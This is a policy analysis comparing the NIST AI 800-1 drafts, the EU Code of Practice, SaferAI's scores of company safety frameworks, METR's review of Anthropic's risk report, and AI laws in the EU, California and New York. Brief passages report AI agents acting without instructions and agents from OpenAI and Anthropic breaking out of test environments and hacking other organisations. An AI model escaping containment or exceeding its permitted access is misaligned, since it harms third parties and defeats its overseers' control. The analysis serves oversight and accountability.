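In its response to NIST's 2024 draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed arranging the draft's seven objectives by stage of model development, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. An engineer could then find the guidance for the current stage without searching all seven objectives.

NIST kept the seven objectives but added a diagram that places them around the life cycle. The diagram shows planning, protection and disclosure as potentially relevant at every stage, which is a reasonable argument against following the objectives in a strict sequence. NIST also moved the forecast of a model's abilities ahead of the threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the extra detail on timelines.

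IAPS also wanted to split the objective on post-release misuse into two, because collecting information about misuse and responding to it are different jobs. A company might detect a fraud ring but have nobody with authority to close the ring's accounts until days later. NIST kept a single objective and retitled it "Monitor and respond to misuse".

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a mechanism to track misuse after deployment. In the draft, NIST had already told developers to send verified reports to incident databases, but it let each developer define what to report. Two companies could therefore count the same kind of event differently, so their figures could not be added together. In the 2025 draft, NIST added other developers to the list of recipients but still let each developer define what to report.

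Schuett and colleagues wanted reports to include near misses, to distinguish safety incidents from security incidents, and in some cases to go directly to the government. If a model is about to make hacking much easier, for instance, officials could strengthen defences before its release. NIST moved away from including near misses. Its 2024 draft called for reports of "incidents and hazards", but its 2025 draft mentions only misuse incidents. A hazard is something that could cause harm but hasn't yet, so the 2024 wording gave developers more reason to report a flaw they had found before any criminal did.

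The Center for Data Innovation also warned that misuse could spread through networks of AI agents. The GovAI researchers explained that a developer might see nothing suspicious in any one agent's output, because the harm comes from what several agents do together. They suggested monitoring the effects of agents' actions and giving agents a way to identify themselves to the services they use. The monitoring practices in the 2025 draft don't mention agents. This omission looks more serious after the incidents of 2026, although they mostly involved agents acting without instructions rather than criminals directing them.

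### Changes that NIST did not announce

NIST's announcement listed five improvements, which concerned marginal risk, open models, the supply chain, the measurement appendix and the appendices on particular dangers. The two texts also differ in ways the announcement did not list, and several of these edits reduce what developers are expected to do.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
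|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer | Consider independence among several factors |
| A release whose risk the developer can't manage | Decide whether to modify, delay or cancel it | Decide whether to modify or delay it |
| A model that no practical safeguard can protect | Change the development plan or don't develop the model | Change the plan, including by delaying development if necessary |
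| Who receives details of risk management | Independent recipients with the power to publicise failings | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

The last change is probably the most important. The purpose of sharing these details went from accountability in the 2024 draft to advancing the science of AI safety in the 2025 draft. A competitor may learn a lot from another company's threat profiles, but it has little reason to tell the public that the company's safety team is too small.

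SIIA had criticised the transparency objective for other reasons. It warned that companies might hesitate to release models if disclosure exposed them to legal liability, and that published details could guide criminals. The second concern is a good reason to restrict who sees a threat profile, but not to drop independent readers, who can keep it confidential at least as well as a competitor can. The Stanford scholars wanted stronger guidance on evaluation by third parties, but NIST moved away from this on red teams. Researchers at Princeton CITP (2024), the university's centre for information technology policy, had particularly praised the 2024 draft's emphasis on transparency and researchers' access to models.

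Some of the unannounced edits did not favour developers. The 2024 draft protected employees and contractors who reported problems, and the 2025 draft adds channels for the public to do so. Transparency reports should now cover tests before and after deployment, and plans for improving safety and security. The 2025 draft also keeps the protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

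### The drafts of the EU Code

Drafting the EU Code of Practice raised similar disputes, but more was at stake because companies can use the Code to show that they comply with a law. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025.

The drafters first had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. The November draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By March, the drafters had cut the compulsory list to the four risks in the final text. They had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a separate list of risks for companies to consider.

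Civil society groups objected that companies would treat the separate list as optional. A counterargument is that discrimination usually depends on how a customer uses a model. If a bank's loan system rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, the bank knows far more about the problem than the model's developer, and other laws already apply to the bank. But if thousands of banks build on one biased model, only the developer can correct all their systems at once.

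As a compromise, the final text keeps the list of compulsory risks at four but requires companies to search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk from its model, but can conclude that it isn't. The text now lists automated AI research as a capability that can give rise to a risk, rather than as a risk itself.

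The March draft required an independent external assessment of systemic risk before a model reached the market, with exceptions for sufficiently safe models and for companies that could not find a qualified assessor. Industry groups called this burdensome. Their objection has some merit, since few people can test a model for biological dangers and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But without an external assessment, only the company that profits from a release would judge the evidence.

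The final text still requires outsiders, but only for model evaluations. They test what the model can do, whereas outside assessors could also have questioned whether the company was right to call the risk acceptable. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code is still stricter about independence than the 2025 draft of AI 800-1, in which a red team's independence is only one factor to consider.

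### Who takes part, and what is open now

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of AI 800-1, while nearly 1,000 participants joined the EU process. These counts are a poor guide to whose interests were represented. SIIA submitted one letter on behalf of hundreds of companies, and the letter does not show which members wanted the practices softened and which would have accepted them. By contrast, several letters defending open models made much the same argument. NIST was not holding a vote, so a letter that repeats an argument should have little influence unless it adds new evidence.

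Two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024), commented jointly on the first draft, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) also commented on the second. The Center for AI Policy commented twice, first in *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

People harmed by misuse are less able to comment on the drafts. A hospital that has lost its records to ransomware knows things about the damage that a developer doesn't, but it is unlikely to have staff who can spend a week on a technical draft. There was also more to read in the second round. The guidance in the 2024 draft took up 17 pages, while the cyber appendix of the 2025 draft starts on page 47. NIST could reach these people more easily by interviewing them than by extending the deadline.

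Some commenters could also advise the drafters outside the public consultations. Jonas Schuett of GovAI belonged to a task force of the consortium that advised NIST's AI Safety Institute, and SIIA urged NIST to work closely with that task force before finishing the guidelines. In the EU, the developers of large models had separate workshops with the experts who drafted the Code, and campaigners complained that this gave companies too much influence. Drafters need to know whether a practice is feasible, and developers are often the only ones who can tell them. Publishing what developers say in such meetings would let others challenge it.

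NIST's two 2026 drafts on measurement address part of what commenters asked for. SIIA wanted NIST to prioritize the science of measuring misuse, the Stanford scholars wanted better guidance on reproducible evaluations, and the GovAI researchers recommended studies of human uplift to check other tests. The draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, was open for comment until 31 March 2026, and the draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, is open until 22 February 2027.

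Neither draft is well suited to reopening the disputes about open weights, independent oversight or limits on risk. But commenters on the uplift draft can still influence the important choice of whether a study's control group should use an older model or no AI.

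## How company frameworks score against the standards

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published scores for all twelve company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks each framework against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on the procedure by Campos and colleagues, which uses risk tolerances and paired indicators and adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

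The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

On each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% only if it could hardly be better. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do.

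| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
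| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and expected low scores from a young industry, so a score of 34% does not mean failure as it would in a school exam.

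The frameworks did comparatively well on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%. All twelve scored 0% on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, because none included this commitment. Eight scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Most frameworks did not provide for an executive responsible for risk.

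### What a company could gain by copying its peers

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best company on every criterion. It came to 51%, almost three times the median score. A company could therefore improve its framework a great deal by adopting what other companies' frameworks already include.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. G42, for example, scored 90% for a management committee dedicated to AI risk, while ten companies scored 0%. Frontier developers could learn from such examples, but a company with less capable models can also promise more easily, because it may never have to follow through.

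The ceiling was 75% for governance and only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines, but that good methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet.

The 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks too low, however. OpenAI alone scored 28%, so the ceiling could be the same only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any of the risk analysis criteria. But G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, and OpenAI scored 10%. The ceiling and the overall figure of 51% should therefore both be higher, and companies have more to learn from one another about risk analysis than the published figure indicates.

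### Scoring one criterion

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether a framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area of danger. The company can describe this maximum without giving a number.

Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve. For each area, its framework described catastrophic outcomes the company must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50%. It set a limit for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment.

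Meta's 75% is debatable because its list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how likely one of them would have to be before Meta held back a model. A stricter scorer could have given 25%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, that change would lower Meta's total by 50 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.8 points, removing most of its one-point lead over Google DeepMind.

The next criterion is whether a company sets a risk tolerance that combines probability and severity, and no company scored more than 10% on it. Companies also scored almost nothing on consulting the public about their limits and on justifying departures from the norms of other industries. With these criteria included, Meta's score for setting a risk tolerance falls to 22%, still the highest of the twelve companies.

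The scoring rewards a company for having a limit, whether or not it is sensible. A company that clearly announced a reckless limit would score better on this criterion than a cautious company with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with capability thresholds and audits, since a company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model or choose weak auditors.

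### Comparisons that measure something else

In an Oxford-led comparison published in October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues went through the steps of risk management in five companies' frameworks and the ISO and IEC standards. Without assigning scores, they noted where the frameworks and standards agreed, where they differed and how each could be improved by drawing on the other.

The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues can reveal faults in both the standards and the company frameworks, whereas a score can only measure how far a company falls short of the chosen criteria. They credit the companies with practical tools such as capability thresholds. The standards are better at making an organisation justify its limits, connect its test results to actual risk, and check whether its risk management as a whole is working. The researchers recommend combining the two. But a reader can't use their comparison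 to rank companies or measure whether a company has improved since last year.

The Berkeley Profile took a third approach. Its first version, in 2023, applied draft guidance retrospectively to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. This kind of test is mainly useful for finding out whether developers could follow the guidance. It examines what companies did with particular models rather than what they promise to do with future ones.

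Broader ratings can put the same companies in a different order. In the editions that Stelling and colleagues cite, AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas and comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also put Google DeepMind ahead. Both ratings include factors such as safety research and published test results. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's on threat scenarios and on monitoring after release. The broader ratings are more useful to an investor who wants to know which company is safer, and SaferAI's to a regulator checking what a company has committed to.

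### Who chose the criteria

SaferAI graded the companies against its own proposal, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could lose marks. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the proposal and the scoring study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this connection.

The proposal also differs from an ISO standard. ISO 31000 doesn't include the proposal's paired indicators, lets an organisation express its limits in words, and doesn't require it to publish them. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still get a low score. The scores measure how far a company is from one group's adaptation of the standards, and only indirectly how far it is from the standards themselves.

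The companies' ranking depends on the weights. If governance were left out and the other three areas counted equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, Anthropic would have 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. There is no obvious reason for governance to count for exactly a quarter. But no plausible weighting would produce high scores, since no company reached 50% in any area.

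Stelling and colleagues have some good replies. They published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the quotations behind each score, so a sceptic can change a judgement and recalculate the result. Many of the criteria match practices that experts supported in a 2023 survey, and some resemble provisions of the EU Code. These replies are more convincing on whether the criteria are reasonable than on whether they are complete, because the scores cannot show whether SaferAI overlooked a useful practice.

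### How far scorers agree

One researcher first scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how closely people would agree if they scored the frameworks separately, because the reviewers had already seen the first scores and the study reports no measure of agreement.

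The team acknowledges that reasonable people might differ over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. With equal weights, one such difference changes a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three in the same direction would reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. A scorer who was stricter with everyone would lower the totals without changing the order much.

The study also has small inconsistencies. G42's internal audit score is 25% in one passage and 10% in another, and its governance score is 38% in the tables but 42% in the discussion. They don't affect the main result, but they make gaps of two or three points unreliable. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is much too large for such inconsistencies to explain.

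### Whether other industries are the right comparison

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI developers have had a few years, and they must prepare for abilities that no model has yet. It may be unfair to mark them down for lacking a numerical risk tolerance when nobody knows how to calculate the risk reliably.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, but they think AI may need more foresight than older industries. An airline can investigate a crash and change its procedures before the next flight, whereas some AI disasters could be irreversible. The researchers also argue that investors, regulators and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

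The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. A limit such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%", the researchers' example of a measurable safeguard threshold, requires a test that predicts how real attackers will behave, and developers may not have one. Setting up an internal audit department requires no new science, yet seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Some of them, such as Amazon and Meta, are large listed companies, which normally have such a department. The comparison with other industries is therefore fairest in governance, where many companies also scored badly.

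### Scores go out of date

The study covers the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so it is not a score for the current policy. Version 2.2 tied for the highest score, 50%, on commitments to stop development if safeguards prove inadequate. Later versions have narrower commitments to delay, but Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which could raise its score on other criteria.

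Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost marks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but its August revision said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaces the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

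A company may have good reasons for such changes, such as correcting a threshold that measures the wrong thing. But neither company explained these revisions, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed mistakes or weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues contrast them with Anthropic's removal of its unilateral promise to pause, which the company justified at length. Publishing a list of changes, with reasons, would take a company very little effort.

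### What companies do in practice

A company may do more or less than it promises, and readers can't tell which from its framework alone. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. A company could also be careful in practice but keep its public commitments vague because its lawyers worry about liability.

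A lapse at Anthropic shows how large the gap can be. In May 2025, the company first released models with filters to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force for most of those eleven months, and SaferAI gave it 40% for safeguards against misuse, the joint highest score. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous customers to be planning an attack, but 133 million is still a large number of conversations to leave unfiltered.

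Anthropic itself made the lapse public in its *Risk Report* (2026), but only after the filters had been off for most of a year. The report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. An outside auditor might have found the problem sooner by comparing the filter's logs with the list of people using the model.

### METR's review of the August risk report

The August report also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to prepare safeguards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold.

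METR, which had access to a private version of the report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite than the public one. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

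The public statement was consistent with the indicator's value of 1.97, but the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap between that value and two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, when its own staff considered it plausible that they had crossed it.

METR then made its own estimate for October, with access to internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and staff. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly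 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

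Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. METR still kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered, which gave it more freedom than any company's framework promised in 2025.

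The review gave the public a fuller account than the company's report alone. An earlier review may also have led a company to change its report. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the update anticipated. Scoring a framework could not have done this, because the reviewers needed the company's unpublished figures.

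### Whether following standards reduces harm

These comparisons would matter more if there were good evidence that developers who follow risk management standards cause less harm. Stelling and colleagues say that moving from the median to the peer ceiling could substantially improve safety, assuming that better frameworks reduce risk.

That assumption is hard to test. In a contractor's report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared method for measuring how developing AI standards affects innovation and trust. Relatively few projects in the main ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI have concerned measurement, and none has dealt with monitoring how deployed systems affect society.

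Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, an account of how a standard should lead to its goal. For a red-teaming standard, the theory might be that experts spend time drafting it (the inputs and activities), a standards body publishes it (the output), developers then test their models more thoroughly (the outcome), and fewer criminals get past the safeguards (the goal). Evaluators can measure each stage. If developers ignore the standard, for example, it may need publicity because they haven't heard of it, or revision because it doesn't suit their work.

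Evaluators also need to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Comparing companies that adopt it with those that don't can overstate its effect, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. Suppose ten adopters average two misuse incidents each in the following year, while ten other companies average four. If the adopters had averaged three the year before and the others five, both groups improved by one, and the standard may have made no difference.

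Random assignment would help with this problem, but Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive and recommends a feasibility study before any evaluation. Using existing data can be much cheaper, but for frontier AI the data may be misleading. A company that adopts a standard on monitoring will probably detect more incidents, so it could look more dangerous than a company that doesn't monitor for them.

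Catastrophes are too rare for evaluators to judge a standard by counting them. If the chance of one were 1% a year and a standard halved it, the average wait would rise from 100 years to 200, and nobody could confirm the improvement in time to act on it. Evaluators would have to measure something that comes before a catastrophe, such as how often independent red teams get past a company's filters before and after it adopts the standard.

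The best evidence for the standards is indirect. Ziosi and colleagues point to decades of use in high-stakes sectors, but those sectors also had regulators, accident investigations and steadily better equipment, so their safety record can't show how much the standards contributed. Standards can also do harm, and Lane notes that governments can use them as trade barriers.

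## How laws use standards and company frameworks

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity but no fine under any AI law. California can now seek penalties for this, and New York will be able to from January 2027. In the EU, companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with a binding law.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A town that wants safer swimming pools could write its rules in at least three ways. It could make each operator write, publish and follow a chemical safety plan. It could require every operator to meet a specific technical standard for hose couplings. Or it could impose a general duty to protect swimmers and accept compliance with an industry code as evidence that an operator has met that duty.

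The choice affects who sets the detailed rules. An operator that writes its own plan can change its legal duties by rewriting the plan. If the town names a standard without specifying an edition, the committee that writes the standard decides what operators must do. An operator that doesn't want to follow the industry code can protect swimmers another way, but it has to convince the town that its way works.

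AI laws take three approaches to standards and company frameworks. California and New York require large developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. Colorado's 2024 AI statute refers to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework by name. The EU's AI Act imposes general duties and lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and to others that the EU's AI Office designates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Act words these duties broadly and doesn't specify how to comply. The Code gives developers those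 details.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission confirms that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits put some pressure on companies to sign.

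About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Kroet (2025). Six of the twelve companies in METR's survey of frameworks are on the Commission's list as signatories to the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA aren't on the list either, nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

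Developers that haven't signed the Code still have the four duties, so for them it is mainly a reference point. If Meta manages a risk differently from the signatories, it has to persuade the Commission that its method is adequate, while a signatory can cite the Code, which the Commission has already approved.

The AI Act allows developers to rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. As of December 2026, the EU does not appear to have published one for models with systemic risk. The European standards bodies started with high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the Code may remain the main reference for some time.

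### The first test of the EU's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about their risk management, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also commission independent evaluations with access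 to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The first cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

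The AI Act exempts research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the agents escaped during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing. Both companies signed the Code, which requires them to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

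If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU could fine a company for carelessly assessing the risks of a model on sale, but not those of a more powerful model it has not released. That would be a large gap, since developers now face serious risks well before release.

### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

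The statute requires each of these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). They include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The first subject listed is the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

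The law doesn't name any standard or require a company to adopt one. A developer could probably comply either by building its whole process on ISO 31000 or by explaining in a paragraph why it borrows only the vocabulary. The disclosure is still useful because company frameworks have often ignored the standards altogether, and readers can now ask why.

SB 53 deals with several weaknesses of the voluntary frameworks:

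- A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI removed details from their frameworks without explaining why.
- A company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This covers some of the period before release that may fall outside the EU's law.
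- A company that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.
- Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The law also avoids part of the moving-baseline problem. It excludes the risk from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to ignore a danger because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same instructions.

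The scope is also narrow because "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons, a model committing certain crimes autonomously, or a model evading control.

SB 53 can also turn federal guidance into a binding rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document with incident reporting rules at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that does so but doesn't fully comply with the document violates state law, even if the document is voluntary for everyone else.

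### How California checks compliance

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The bill once set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft also required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires companies to explain how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved with each new model.

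*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

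*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), describes the arrangement more favourably. It explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

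ARI's description fits the statute better. The state receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the law protects employees who report violations, but no agency has a routine duty to inspect a company's tests or safeguards. For example, if a framework requires two people to approve access to the weights, an official reading the company's summary would probably not discover that engineers skip the second approval. An employee might report it, so the whistleblower protections matter more than they would under a law with audits.

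More than a year after California's law passed, Singer and colleagues still treat basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want better evaluation and assessment of models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that automates AI research. Their report is mainly a guide to making the law work, and its writers have inside knowledge of the subject. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

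More public evidence should follow in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both summaries will combine and anonymise the information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company's framework failed.

California's technology department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. CSIS found that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's lower threshold therefore covers more models, though the true counts are probably higher because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use.

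### New York and Illinois

New York passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, then rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists the same ten subjects as SB 53, but a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state a stronger basis for rejecting a vague framework.

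New York also creates an office within its financial regulator to run the law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also pay a share of the office's costs, and this money can fund staff to read their frameworks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

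| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with a link to New York |
| Use of voluntary documents | Companies can show compliance through the Code | Companies must publish and follow their own framework | Companies must publish and follow their own detailed framework |
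| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

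Legislators removed whistleblower protections from New York's law, making it weaker than California's in that respect. They also removed a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. CSIS notes that stricter state proposals have generally failed, while those close to companies' existing practices have become law.

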